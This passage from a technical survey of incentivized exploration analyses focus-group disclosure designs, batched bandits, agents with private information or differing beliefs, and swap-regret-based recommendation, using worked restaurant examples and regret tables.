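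The general guarantee is far weaker. For n₀ = 3, groups have four members and the proof gives p = 1/81. With a million agents, the bound on each second-level agent's loss is 1.3, but no agent in this model can lose more than 1/3 on average. It takes about 100 million agents for the bound to fall below 1/3. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for understanding how regret grows with T.

A rate of T^(2/3) is typical of algorithms that fix their exploration schedule in advance. The platform sets up the same number of groups whether the restaurants differ a little or a lot in quality. If it knew the gap Δ, it could use about log T/Δ² groups. In the example, that would be 5,500 groups instead of 24,000, and regret would fall to about 800. Designs with more levels can reach a rate of √T without knowing the gap.

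### Reviews that reach every group

The groups must be independent of each other. Suppose restaurant A pleases 60% of diners and restaurant B pleases 40%. Before the groups begin, one food critic reviews A, another reviews B, and everyone reads both reviews. As in the earlier example of two options tried once each, with probability 0.16 A gets a bad review and B a good one, and nobody ever returns to A. All 24,000 groups then start with the same misleading reviews. With a million agents, this adds at least 0.16 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 32,000 to expected regret.

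Immorlica and colleagues show that this can happen with any two options whose means lie between 1/4 and 3/4. They give the example of celebrities whose experiences become known outside the platform, where it can't control what people read.

### Too much information at the start of a group

A group can also fail if many isolated people feed their results into it. Suppose reviews take time to appear, so the first 100 diners see none and all go to A, which everyone prefers at the start. The next diner sees all 100 reviews and tries B only if A's average is below 0.5. If A pleases 60% of diners, the chance of that is about 2%. With a single review, it would be 40%. With 1,000 reviews, it is less than one in a billion, so the group will almost certainly never try B, even if B is better.

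In the general version, R isolated agents all take the option that everyone prefers at first, and its true mean is higher than people's estimate of the other option. The chance that anyone in the group tries the other option then shrinks exponentially with R. Immorlica and colleagues want this chance to be of order 1/T² and state that R of order √(log T) is enough, but exponential decay requires R of order log T. This correction doesn't change the conclusion that the members of a group must see one another's results one at a time.

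The platform can avoid most delays by assigning new arrivals to the groups in rotation. With 24,000 groups, 23,999 other people arrive between one member of a group and the next, which leaves plenty of time for a review to appear.

### Groups that are partly connected

Immorlica and colleagues show that the design tolerates some leakage, such as members of one group seeing another group's results. This is because the regret proof uses the groups only to guarantee a minimum number of results for each option. If a fixed share of the groups stays isolated, those groups can supply that minimum, whatever the others do.

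The argument for a single group also extends to clusters of connected groups. Suppose there are two options, each cluster has at most m members, and at least one member sees n₀ earlier results. With probability at least (1/3)^m, everyone in the cluster gets a reward of 0. In that case, if all the results that member sees come from the same option, the member will switch to the other one. Every cluster therefore has some chance of trying both options, and as long as the clusters are separate from each other, regret grows at the same rate but with a worse constant. If groups of four are connected in pairs, the guaranteed chance of exploring falls from 1/81 per group to 1/6,561 per pair. The food critics cause a failure because they connect all the groups into a single cluster.

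The platform can also make the groups larger or add more of them without changing the growth rate, as long as the total number of group members rises by at most a constant factor.

Two friends in different groups might notice that the same restaurant has different ratings. The platform could put people who know each other, such as family members, in the same group. The differences also matter less in the second level, where everyone sees the full history. If a new restaurant opens, the simplest solution is to start again with new groups.

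### Strong initial beliefs make groups expensive

Immorlica and colleagues also ran simulations with two options to find out how much exploration a focus group provides. A planner who could give orders to a group of P members would have each option tried P/2 times. When the members choose for themselves, they try the options N₁ and N₂ times on average. The cost of relying on their choices is

(P/2)/min(N₁, N₂).

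The paper prints the inverse of this ratio, but its text describes larger values as worse, so the version given here must be the intended one. A value of 1 means the group explores as evenly as a planner would. For the groups of four in the restaurant example, the ratio is 2/1.016, or about 2, so the platform needs about twice as many groups as a planner would to get the same number of reviews of B.

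The researchers ran one set of simulations with 100,000 repetitions and another with 20,000. They tried gaps of 0.05 and 0.1 between the options and varied how far agents' estimates could be from the observed average, using constants of 0 and 0.1 in place of 1/16. The threshold n₀ mattered most. The loss was acceptable when n₀ was small but rose quickly as n₀ increased.

This agrees with the limit that Sellke and Slivkins found for recommendations, where the number of agents needed grows exponentially with the strength of people's beliefs. In a focus group, bad luck has to last long enough to overcome those beliefs. Suppose diners keep going to A, which pleases 60% of them, until they have seen n₀ reviews. The next diner then tries B if A's average is below 0.5:

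| Reviews needed before diners pay attention (n₀) | Chance that the next diner tries B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 101 | 2% |
| 401 | About 1 in 40,000 |

Groups also have to be larger when beliefs are stronger, so fewer fit into the same population. With n₀ = 401, each group needs 402 members, and a million agents make up fewer than 2,500 groups. Even if the platform put everyone into a group, the chance that anybody tried B would be only about 6%.

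## Reaching the best possible regret rate with more levels

To reduce regret from the two-level design's T^(2/3) to √T, people must explore more when two restaurants are close in quality, even though the platform has fixed in advance what each person will see.

### Why a fixed schedule can't beat T^(2/3)

Suppose an algorithm explores two options for N rounds on a fixed schedule, and all later choices rely on the results of those rounds. Slivkins outlines a proof that its regret is of order T^(2/3) on some problem. The algorithm must try one option at least N/2 times, and if that option is much worse than the other, regret is of order N. But N results can't reliably reveal a gap smaller than about 1/√N. On a problem with a gap of that size, later agents lose about T/√N in total. The two losses are equal when N is T^(2/3), which makes each loss T^(2/3) as well.

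In *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, a study of advertising auctions, Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) prove a more general version of this limit. Immorlica and colleagues summarise it as holding whenever each round either ignores past results or produces a result that no later choice uses.

Exploring less would reduce regret on easy problems, where one option is clearly better, but it would increase worst-case regret. If worst-case regret is T^γ, regret on easy problems is still at least about T^(2(1−γ)). Ignoring constant factors, a platform with a million agents that accepted worst-case regret of 32,000 instead of 10,000 could still have regret of about 1,000 on an easy problem.

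An adaptive algorithm avoids this trade-off by exploring only until the better option is clear from the data. A platform with a fixed disclosure plan can't copy this directly, because it can't add focus groups when the early results are close. Immorlica and colleagues instead arrange the plan so that the same people exploit if the gap between the options is large and explore if it is small.

### A middle level that explores only when necessary

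The three-level policy for two options divides the focus groups into σ blocks and assigns a set of middle-level agents to each block. These agents see all the results from the focus groups in their own block and no other results, not even one another's. Everyone else is in the third level and sees the full history.

If the gap is large, the better option has the higher average in every block, so all the middle-level agents take it. If the gap is small, the option with the higher average varies by chance from block to block. Each middle-level agent takes the option that looks best in the block they see, so together they explore both.

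Take the diners from the earlier restaurant example, who go by average ratings and try restaurant A first. Suppose the platform forms 1,000 focus groups of four and divides them into 20 blocks of 50. It assigns 2,500 middle-level diners to each block, or 50,000 in total. For comparison, consider a two-level design with 3,000 focus groups. With a million diners, and if those in the last level judge only by the results of the levels before them, regret is roughly as follows:

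| Diners pleased by A and by B | Middle-level diners who choose A | Regret with three levels | Regret with two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.3% | 530 | 1,500 |
| 60% and 65% | 27% | 800 | 450 |
| 60% and 61% | 46% | 350 | 1,700 |

In the last row, the two-level design leaves a one in six chance that A looks better after the focus groups, in which case everyone else goes to the wrong restaurant. With three levels, the middle level adds about 23,000 visits to A and 27,000 to B, which cuts this risk to about 1%.

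The middle level is wasted in the second row. The two-level design's 3,000 groups are already enough to detect a gap of 0.05, while the three-level design's small blocks mislead about a quarter of the middle-level diners. But the platform doesn't know the gap when it plans, and the worst result across these three cases is 800 with three levels and 1,700 with two.

### Four sizes of gap

Let T₁ be the number of focus groups in each block, and T₂ the number of middle-level agents assigned to it. Immorlica and colleagues bound the regret separately for four ranges of the gap. Ignoring constants and logarithms, three of the cases are:

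- **Large gap (above 1/√T₁).** Every block reveals the better option, so only the focus groups lose anything. Regret is at most about T₁.
- **Small gap (between 1/√T₂ and 1/√T₁).** Each option gets at least T₂ tries in the middle level, which is enough for the third level to find the better one. The first two levels have about T₂ agents, who lose at most 1/√T₁ each, so regret is at most about T₂/√T₁.
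- **Negligible gap (below 1/√T₂).** The third level may choose wrongly, but even if all T agents took the worse option, regret would be at most T/√T₂.

These three bounds all equal T^(4/7) when T₁ = T^(4/7) and T₂ = T^(6/7). With a million agents, T₁ is about 2,700 and T₂ is about 139,000. The borders between the cases are at gaps of 0.0027 and 0.019. Regret is about 2,700, compared with 10,000 for two levels.

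In the fourth case, the gap is medium, around 1/√T₁. Some blocks may then mislead their middle-level agents, but it isn't certain that both options will be explored. The third level can still identify the better option, because it sees the combined results of all σ blocks. With logarithms included, the theorem gives regret of order T^(4/7) log T.

The small-gap case depends on luck, and so on the number of blocks. If a block has n results for an option, their average is at least 1/(4√n) above the true mean with probability more than 1/4. The other option's average is equally far below its own mean with probability more than 1/4. A block therefore favours a given option in this way with probability more than 1/16, and the chance that none of the σ blocks does is below (15/16)^σ. A σ proportional to log T makes this chance negligible. (The paper's proof uses a deviation of 1/√n, which has a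 probability of only about 2%, but the later steps need only a quarter of that deviation.)

The lucky results must also outweigh the agents' own biases, so designs with more than two levels need agents' estimates to stay close to the data. In this model, an agent's estimate can differ from the observed average by up to 1/(16√n), a quarter of the lucky deviation. If it could differ by 1/(4√n), every middle-level agent might prefer the same restaurant whatever their block showed, and nobody would explore the other.

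### How the exponent falls with each level

The same balancing works with L levels. Let T_ℓ be the group size at level ℓ. If the gap is between 1/√T_ℓ and 1/√T_(ℓ−1), agents explore through level ℓ and lose about T_ℓ/√T_(ℓ−1) in total. To make this loss the same for every range of gaps, each group size must equal the target regret times the square root of the size before it. Starting from T₁ equal to the target regret and ending at T, this gives regret of

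T^(2^(L−1)/(2^L − 1)),

apart from logarithms. Without constants, the rates are:

| Levels | Exponent | Regret with a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| Limit | 1/2 | 1,000 |

With L levels, regret exceeds √T by a factor of T^(1/(2^(L+1) − 2)). Each extra level roughly halves the exponent in this factor, so about log log T levels are enough to reduce it to a constant. For a million agents, that is about four levels, and going from two levels to three gives about four-fifths of the possible reduction.

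These exponents come from research on clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in batches and see the results only when a batch is complete. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) chose batch sizes for trials of two treatments and proved that no policy with the same number of batches has a better worst-case exponent. One study they mention measured results six months after treatment. It would take a year and a half with their batch sizes, while a standard bandit algorithm could need 56 batches, or 28 years.

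*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of options. It also proved that choosing batch sizes based on earlier results can reduce worst-case regret by at most a factor of about M², where M is the number of batches. Fixing the batch sizes in advance therefore makes worst-case regret only a little worse, as long as the choices within each batch can depend on earlier results.

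The lower bounds for batches don't strictly apply to the disclosure design, because members of a focus group see one another's results as they go. A larger difference is that a doctor can give each treatment to half of a batch, whereas a platform must rely on lucky results, again at every level, to get both options explored.

### Connecting the groups without a huge first level

The obvious way to add levels is to build a tree, but the first level would then need σ^(L−1) blocks. Each group would see σ separate groups in the level below, each of those would see σ more, and so on. No two groups in a level would share any results, so their luck would be independent. With σ = 20 and five levels, however, the first level would have 160,000 blocks, and all their members would choose with very little information.

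Immorlica and colleagues need only σ² groups per level, or 400 in this example. They arrange each level's groups in a square with σ rows and σ columns. Agents in column v see all the groups in row v of the previous level and everything from the levels before it. The paper calls these connections interlaced.

Suppose the gap is small and chance makes restaurant A look best in row 3 and restaurant B in row 7. In the next level, everyone in column 3 chooses A and everyone in column 7 chooses B. Every row of that level crosses both columns, so each agent in the following level sees many results for both restaurants, whichever row they are shown. Chance can again make A look best in some rows and B in others, so exploration continues.

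Unlike in the tree, different groups now see many of the same older results. If these made up most of what an agent saw, they could outweigh the random variation in the most recent row. The proof therefore requires each level's groups, up to the second-to-last level, to be at least σ⁴ times as large as the previous level's.

### Gaps that are neither large nor small

The medium-gap case becomes harder with more than three levels. If luck has made both options look good in some rows, only one of the σ groups in a row may have chosen a given option, or nearly all of them may have, so the number of results for that option can vary by a factor of σ.

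This widens the range of gaps for which the next level's behaviour is unpredictable. The proof can guarantee lucky results in both directions only if the gap is below about 1/√(σT_ℓ), but T_ℓ results reliably reveal the better option only if the gap is above about √(log T/T_ℓ). Since σ is proportional to log T, these limits differ by a factor of order log T, compared with √(log T) in the three-level design. For gaps between the limits, some agents in the next level may choose the worse option, but the level might not explore both options enough to guide later agents.

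To solve this, Immorlica and colleagues pair every group from the second level onward with an "amplifying group", which sees the same results as the ordinary group but has σ − 1 times as many agents. The next level doesn't see the amplifying groups' results, but all later levels do. If agents in one level explore both options and agents in the next can't tell which is better, agents in the level after that see about σ²T_ℓ results for each option, which is enough to decide.

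Showing the extra results to the next level as well would not help. Like making every group larger, it would move the uncertain range to smaller gaps without removing it.

The construction also works for more than two options, but the constants grow exponentially with the number of options. For an option to look best in a given row, its average must be unusually high while the averages of all its close competitors are unusually low. With five similar options, the bound on the probability of this is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, compared with 1/16 for two options.

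### Losing less on easy problems

The exponents above are for the worst case. A design that aims only for √T in the worst case also loses about that much when one restaurant is clearly better, because its first level is large whatever the gap. With a second choice of group sizes, Immorlica and colleagues obtain regret of order

min(1/Δ, √T),

up to powers of log T. The platform doesn't need to know Δ. With a million agents and a gap of 0.1, this is 10 instead of 1,000, before the logarithmic factors.

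In this version, the first level has σ⁴ focus groups in each block, and the groups in each later level are σ⁴ times as large as those in the level before. When the gap is large, an early, small level has enough data to identify the better option, and all later agents take it. Exploration continues through more levels when the gap is small. The design needs about log T/log log T levels, and Gao and colleagues prove that any batched algorithm needs at least on the order of that many batches to achieve such a rate.

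Each agent also sees a reasonable share of the history, at least in theory. The number of earlier agents whose results agent t sees is at least t divided by some power of log T, because everyone sees all but the most recent levels, and the levels grow only by powers of log T. The platform can also use the multi-level design for only a small fraction of the agents, such as the first T/log T, and show everyone after that the full history. Regret stays at the same rate apart from logarithms, and the later agents each lose only about 1/√T.

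### What the constants mean for a million agents

The proofs set σ = 1,024 log T. The paper gives no worked example with this value, but for a million agents, log T is about 13.8 and σ is about 14,000. Every level of the multi-level design has σ² ordinary groups, or about 200 million. Even with one agent in each group, a single level would need about 200 times as many agents as there are, so the theorem gives no guarantee at this size.

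A larger population doesn't help much. The number of groups in one level exceeds the whole population until T is about 400 million, and the groups must also be large. Other parts of the design have similar problems:

- In the three-level policy, the formulas call for about 300 million middle-level agents when T is a million. The middle level alone is larger than T until T reaches about 4 × 10²⁴.
- For the multi-level policy with worst-case group sizes, the paper's proof requires T^(1/2^L) to be at least σ⁴. With three levels, this means a T of about 10¹⁸⁰.
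- The powers of log T in the min(1/Δ, √T) bound include a factor of σ⁸. With a million agents, that is more than 10³³.

These figures rule out the design as set up in the proofs, but they don't show that several levels are useless in practice. Immorlica and colleagues chose σ to make the proofs work and did not try to minimize it. The luck argument alone needs a σ of only about 31 log T to keep the chance of failure below 1/T². For a million agents, that is about 430, which still means 185,000 groups per level.

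The restaurant example with 20 blocks uses far fewer, and its three-level design has a lower worst result than the two-level one. This works because the example accepts a small risk of failure and assumes that diners follow the averages exactly. But a smaller σ is not enough for more levels. Even with σ = 20, the proof's growth factor of σ⁴ is 160,000 per level, so a population of a million would run out almost immediately. A practical design would need levels that grow more slowly, which the proof doesn't cover.

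In simulations without incentive problems, batched algorithms performed well while adapting only a few times. Gao and colleagues simulated 50,000 rounds with three options, one with a mean of 0.6 and two with means of 0.5. An algorithm with four batches performed nearly as well as one that could react after every round. Perchet and colleagues simulated two options whose means differed by 0.1. With normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, their method had lower regret with five batches than a standard algorithm had with about 50.

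In both cases, the algorithm could assign options directly. Immorlica and colleagues simulated only the focus groups, so their results don't show how well the higher levels would work with people who choose for themselves.

### Extra links that the design can tolerate

Like the two-level design, the larger designs tolerate some leakage between groups. Immorlica and colleagues list several changes that preserve the regret rates. They omit the proofs, which they say require only minor adjustments to the analysis.

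All the size parameters can again increase by a constant factor. The members of a focus group can also have extra connections among themselves, or see a few additional people's results. The enlarged group can have at most twice the required number of members. It must still contain a chain of the required length, and only its last member can pass information to the rest of the design.

The three-level design still works if each middle-level agent also sees the results of up to about √T₁ additional first-level agents from any blocks, even if these are the same agents for everyone. With a million agents and constant factors ignored, √T₁ is about 50. Adding 50 shared results to 2,700 others typically changes an average by about 0.001, while the lucky deviations are about 0.005 or more, so the blocks remain different enough for both options to be explored.

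The paper has no similar result for extra links between the higher levels of the multi-level design, where the platform must keep track of which groups see which. Immorlica and colleagues also say it is less clear that rotating new arrivals among the groups and leaving out late reviews would be enough to handle delays.

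## Agents with private information or different beliefs, 2016 to 2026

The schedule that gets one of the first three agents to try option 2 works only if agents can't see one another's choices. Suppose agent 3 sees agent 2 choose option 1. Agent 2 chooses option 1 only on the principal's advice, which the principal gives only if option 1's reward, r, is above 0.8. If the principal then recommends option 2 to agent 3, agent 3 can infer, without seeing any reward, that r is above 0.8 and that nobody has tried option 2, so they ignore the recommendation.

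### Agents who see their neighbours' choices

*Economic Recommendation Systems* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2015; appeared at a conference in 2016) studies how much of this leakage a principal can tolerate. In its model, agents belong to a social network and see which options their neighbours chose, but not the rewards.

They start with a schedule that is easier to protect than the earlier one. In the running example, where option 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, it needs three explorers. The principal recommends option 2 to each of them if r is below 0.4, and also if r falls in a range assigned to that explorer:

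- 0.4 to 0.8 for the first
- 0.8 to 0.966 for the second
- 0.966 to 1 for the third

Each range is small enough that r averages at most 0.4 when the explorer hears "option 2", so the explorer loses nothing on average by following that recommendation. The ranges cover every possible r, so at least one of the three explorers tries option 2.

An explorer who sees another explorer take option 1 can rule out values of r below 0.4, and will then refuse to try option 2. Explorers can also learn this indirectly, through a third person. Someone who sees two explorers both take option 2 knows that r is below 0.4 and switches to option 2. If this person instead stays with option 1, a later explorer who sees that choice can rule out values below 0.4.

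The principal therefore picks explorers who are neither neighbours nor neighbours of neighbours of one another, and recommends option 1 to everyone else until exploring ends. If each of T agents has at most T^α neighbours, each explorer rules out about T^(2α) other agents as explorers. With a million agents who have 100 neighbours each, the principal finishes exploring within 40,000 agents. With 500 neighbours each, this bound rises to all one million.

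A few very visible people, such as celebrities, need a further precaution, because many explorers may have seen the same celebrity take option 1. The principal splits the values of r below 0.4 into small groups and switches to a new group whenever a celebrity arrives. The celebrity's choice then reveals nothing about the group now in use. But smaller groups make each recommendation less credible, so with T^β celebrities the number of explorers has to grow like T^β. Each explorer still rules out T^(2α) people, and the total stays small compared with T if

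2α + β < 1.

This result describes growth rates. With a million agents, 100 celebrities and about 32 neighbours for everyone else, 2α + β is 0.83, but the paper's bound on the length of the exploration is 2.7 million agents, more than the whole population.

Bahar and colleagues call the limit tight, but they prove this only for a network in which everyone sees everyone. In such a network, the first person to try option 2 would know they were first, so r would have to average at most 0.4 in the cases where they agreed. That is impossible if they agree for every possible r, because r averages 0.5 overall. Other networks beyond the limit might still allow exploration.

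### Agents who see the previous result

The problem is harder when agents see each other's rewards. In *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users*, Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2018) study an inn where each guest meets the previous one and learns where that guest ate and whether they liked the meal. The town has a familiar restaurant of known quality and a new one that people initially prefer. Guests may abandon the new restaurant too soon, after a few bad meals.

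Advising only every second guest doesn't help. If guest 3 learns that guest 2 chose the familiar restaurant, they can infer that guest 1 either did the same or had a bad meal at the new one.

The innkeeper in the paper instead tells the first guests nothing useful. If they all try the new restaurant and mostly like it, the innkeeper sometimes hides this and acts as if still unsure about the restaurant. During this phase, a guest who meets someone who chose the familiar restaurant hears "try the new one", and can't rule out that the innkeeper knows the new one is good. The phase has to end at some point, which slightly upsets the guests' incentives, so the innkeeper also makes small payments. Any positive budget is enough, but a smaller one requires more guests.

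### When half the agents privately know the history

In both of these models, the principal knows what each agent can see. Chakarov and colleagues drop this assumption. In their version of the running example, each agent sees the whole history with probability 1/2, and the principal can't tell who has seen it.

If the principal could tell which agents were informed, it would give them the advice they wanted and run the usual schedule on the others. Without that knowledge, it faces a conflict whenever r is above 0.4 and nobody has tried option 2. An informed agent prefers option 1, whose reward is r, to option 2, whose reward averages 0.4, but an uninformed agent might be willing to try option 2.

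The usual definition of an incentive-compatible recommendation, extended to this case, requires that the advice be worth following whatever the agent knows. When r is above 0.4, the principal can then recommend only option 1, so nobody tries option 2. The expected loss is the same as under full disclosure, about 72,000 for a million agents.

### Letting some agents refuse

Chakarov and colleagues replace the assumption that agents obey the principal with a weaker one, that agents never choose a dominated option. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every situation consistent with what the agent knows, and strictly better in at least one. The paper calls this Pareto-optimal behaviour. The principal can send any message, including advice that some agents will reject.

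In the running example, the principal can send the same plain recommendations as before, without richer messages. If an agent refuses to try option 2, the principal repeats the recommendation to the next agent. Half the agents are uninformed, so it takes two attempts on average to find one.

The paper's proof says that the advice is right at every stage of the schedule, so uninformed agents don't need to know which stage they are in. This isn't quite true. If agent 3 knew that the schedule was still at its first stage, they would know that agent 2 had refused, and therefore that r was above 0.4. The policy works because agent 3 doesn't know the stage and has to average over three possibilities (with a cutoff of 0.8 for round numbers):

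| Why agent 3 hears "option 2" | Probability | Average gain from following | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 tried it and it paid 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Agent 2 was informed and refused | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| r is above 0.8 and it is agent 3's turn to explore | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

The total is 0.02, so agent 3 should follow. For agent 4 the total is 0.11, because by then somebody has probably tried option 2. Total regret is about 0.58 regardless of how many agents arrive, compared with 0.508 when nobody is informed.

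Agent 3 only narrowly agrees. If more than about 64% of agents were informed, agent 3 would refuse, and the principal would have to wait longer before exploring values of r above 0.8. If all agents are informed, no message can help, because the principal has no information to withhold.

### Which assumptions allow exploration

Chakarov and colleagues compare three standards. The strictest allows the principal to give advice only if it is the agent's single reasonable choice. The second allows any reasonable advice and assumes that agents follow it, even in a tie. Under the third, agents take any undominated option they like. For five examples, the table gives whether regret can grow more slowly than T:

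| Example | Advice must be the only reasonable choice | Agents follow any reasonable advice | Agents take any undominated option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 pays 0.5, and option 2 pays between 0 and 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running example, half the agents informed | No | No | Yes |
| Running example, all agents informed | No | No | No |
| One option pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but nobody knows which is which | No | Yes | Yes |
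| Three options with conflicting beliefs (described below) | No | Yes | No |

The strictest standard fails in every case because of the examples chosen. In the original running example, which has no informed agents, a cutoff of 0.799 gives everyone a strict reason to follow.

In the first row, the two options look equally good at the start, so the principal can't control what agent 1 does. If agent 1 takes option 2, the principal reports its reward to agent 2. If agent 1 takes option 1, the principal sends a random number between 0.5 and 1. When agent 2 receives a number above 0.5, it doesn't know whether the number is real. Option 2 is better if the number is real, and the options are still equal if it isn't, so option 1 is dominated. Simply recommending option 2 in the same cases would have the same effect.

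In the last row, one of options 1 and 2 pays 0 and the other pays 0.5. Option 3 pays 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability. It is reasonable for an agent to always take option 3, because each of the others might pay nothing. But if every agent does this, the principal never learns which of the others pays 0.5, and each agent misses out on 0.125 on average. If agents obeyed the principal, it could find out by having one of them try option 1 once.

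### Agents who are only approximately reasonable

People may not bother to switch options for a tiny improvement. Suppose an agent can take any option unless another is better by more than a small tolerance ε. Chakarov and colleagues show that this can prevent exploration even when no agent has private information.

In their example, option 1 pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. Option 2 pays 0.5 − ε/2 or 0.5 + ε/4, also with equal probability. With ε = 0.04, option 2 pays 0.48 or 0.51, for an average of 0.495. Exact agents start with option 1 because its average, 0.5, is higher. If it pays 0, the next agent tries option 2.

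Tolerant agents may all take option 2, since the difference in averages is only 0.005. Nobody then finds out whether option 1 gives a reward of 1, and each agent loses about 0.25 on average, however small ε is. The principal can't persuade them to try option 1, because it has no data on that option and each agent considers it possible that everyone before them took option 2.

This is a worst case. If even a few agents broke near-ties at random, one of them would soon try option 1.

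The paper also has a milder version, in which agents are tolerant themselves but assume that earlier agents were exact. Regret is at most about εT plus a constant in this version, if the principal could finish exploring within a fixed time with exact agents and no private information. However, in the proof the principal sends agents invented results, which they believe because they are wrong about how earlier agents behaved.

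### Swap regret and advice worth following

Agents may also disagree about how good the options are. The schedules above require the principal to know the agents' beliefs at least roughly. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) removes this requirement by using a stricter kind of regret.

Suppose 1,000 diners follow an app's advice, and restaurant quality changes over time:

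| | Average at A | Average at B | Average at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 diners who heard "A" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 500 diners who heard "B" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The diners get 600 in total. They would have got 550 if everyone had gone to A or everyone to B, and 500 if everyone had gone to C, so by the ordinary measure the app did better than any single choice. But the diners who were told to go to A would each have gained 0.1 by going to C.

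Swap regret measures this. It is the most that diners could have gained in total by following a rule that gives each recommendation its own replacement, such as "whenever the app says A, go to C instead". Here it is 500 × 0.1 = 50.

Suppose a diner thinks they are equally likely to be any of the 1,000. If they hear "A", their expected gain from going to C is 0.1, the average gain over everyone who heard "A". If swap regret were zero, no switch would help on average, whatever the diner believed about the restaurants. The algorithm's guarantee holds for every sequence of rewards, including those this diner considers likely.

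A diner who knows they are number 437 has no such protection, because the app may be using that diner to explore, even if the others do well on average.

### What agents must believe

Real algorithms have some swap regret. For an agent who hears "A", the expected gain from switching is at most

swap regret per arrival / probability of hearing "A".

A rare recommendation could therefore still be bad advice. To rule this out, Ramalingam and colleagues assume that every agent believes each option has at least probability p of beating all the others by at least m. An algorithm with low regret would recommend an option that much better most of the time, so the agent expects to hear each recommendation reasonably often.

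Agents must also believe that rewards change slowly, if at all. Ordinary regret is then close to swap regret, and the principal can use the existing bandit algorithm Exp4.S, which has low regret over every run of consecutive arrivals. The agents' beliefs may be wrong or differ from one another, and the principal doesn't need to know them.

Finally, agents must be unsure of their place in the queue. In the main result, an agent considers every position in some window of L arrivals equally likely. The algorithm's total regret over the window can be of order √T, so the average regret within it can be about √T/L. To keep this average small, L must grow faster than about √T.

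The result is an approximate Bayes–Nash equilibrium. If everyone else follows the advice, no agent expects to gain more than ε by ignoring it. When agents believe that rewards don't change,

ε = mx / (p(m − x)),

where x is the average regret over the window plus a term of order 1/√L for random noise. If x is larger than m, there is no guarantee.

### How unsure do people have to be?

Ramalingam and colleagues assume that agents don't know their exact place in the queue, and consider this assumption mild. They say earlier work covers even agents who know they are customer number 113,495, while theirs needs agents to be unsure of their position by roughly 500 places either way. Agents can still know the time of day.

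The formula requires much more uncertainty than this. With two options and the unstated constant set to 1, a window of 1,000 gives an upper bound of about 1.7 on average regret, even if customer 113,495 is the last to arrive. Average regret cannot exceed 1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee in this case.

For a million agents with the beliefs of the running example, where p is 0.2 for a margin of 0.5, the formula gives:

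| Window of possible positions | Most an agent could gain by ignoring the advice |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | No guarantee |
| 10,000 | No guarantee |
| 100,000 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 |

Agents here must have almost no idea of their place in the order of arrival. This may be true of drivers using a navigation app, but a diner who sees that a restaurant has 12 reviews on a new platform knows they are early. The principal also needs early users most for exploration.

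The principal can tune the algorithm to a shorter window. With L = 10,000, the possible gain falls to about 0.46, but the algorithm then learns mostly from recent arrivals. Ramalingam and colleagues warn that regret over the whole horizon may no longer be sublinear. Summing the regret bounds over all windows gives a bound of order T/√L, which is still sublinear if L grows with T. For a million agents and L = 10,000, this bound is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring logarithms.

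Strong beliefs are still a problem here, as Sellke and Slivkins found they were for agents with a shared prior. If agents follow the advice, the regret bound doesn't depend on their beliefs, but their incentive to follow it does. In the earlier example, people expect two restaurants to please 60% and 40% of diners, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each belief. Keeping the possible gain below 0.1 would then take about 3 billion agents, even if none of them had any idea of their place.

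### Combining the two approaches

Ramalingam and colleagues don't assume that agents share a prior, but they still assume that agents maximise expected reward and have no private information about the options. Their theorem doesn't cover a diner whose friend had a bad meal yesterday, because the average over the queue doesn't reflect that information. Chakarov and colleagues allow private information and assume less about how people choose. But their agents know their place in line, a single try reveals an option's reward, and the positive results are for particular examples rather than a general class of problems. Immorlica and colleagues also assume less about how people choose, but their focus groups work only if leaks are limited.

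The two approaches are hard to combine because they treat small differences in payoff in opposite ways. In an approximate equilibrium, each agent could gain up to ε by ignoring the advice, and the principal gets its data only if agents follow it anyway. In Chakarov and colleagues' example with tolerant agents, the agents use the same kind of leeway to keep choosing option 2, so the principal never learns what option 1 pays.

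## Payment and disclosure compared on the same problems

The table sets out the main approaches, leaving out constants and the number of options.

| Approach | What the agent supplies | What the principal spends | What regret counts | Regret rate | Lower bound | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying records (Abernethy and colleagues) | A record they already hold | At most B on average | Prediction losses on all T records | T/√B, or √T if larger | T/√B when every cost is 1 | Nobody can invent a record |
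| Paying for tries (Wang and Huang) | A try of an option | About log T/Δ | Reward that agents lose | log T/Δ | log T, for regret and for payments | Agents see all results and go by past averages |
| Recommendations (Sellke and Slivkins) | A try of an option | Nothing | Reward that agents lose | √T, plus an initial phase | √T, and the initial phase can be exponential in the strength of beliefs | Agents share a prior, know the policy and learn nothing elsewhere |
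| Focus groups, two levels (Immorlica and colleagues) | A try of an option | Nothing | Reward that agents lose | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) for any fixed exploration schedule | Groups stay separate |
| Focus groups, many levels (same paper) | A try of an option | Nothing | Reward that agents lose | √T | √T | Estimates stay close to the averages, and T is enormous |

Frazier and colleagues' result is missing because it guarantees a share of the best discounted reward, not a regret rate.

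### What the rates measure

The rates T/√B and √T measure different losses. T/√B measures how much worse a company predicts, and it depends on how much the company is willing to spend. √T measures how much worse people eat. So although T/√B is larger than √T when B is less than T, that doesn't make recommendations better than buying records.

There is one case where the rates do line up. If every record costs 1 and the company buys T^(2/3) of them, its regret is of order

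T/√(T^(2/3)) = T^(2/3),

which is also the rate for two-level focus groups, apart from logarithms. With a million arrivals, that means 10,000 records and regret of order 10,000.

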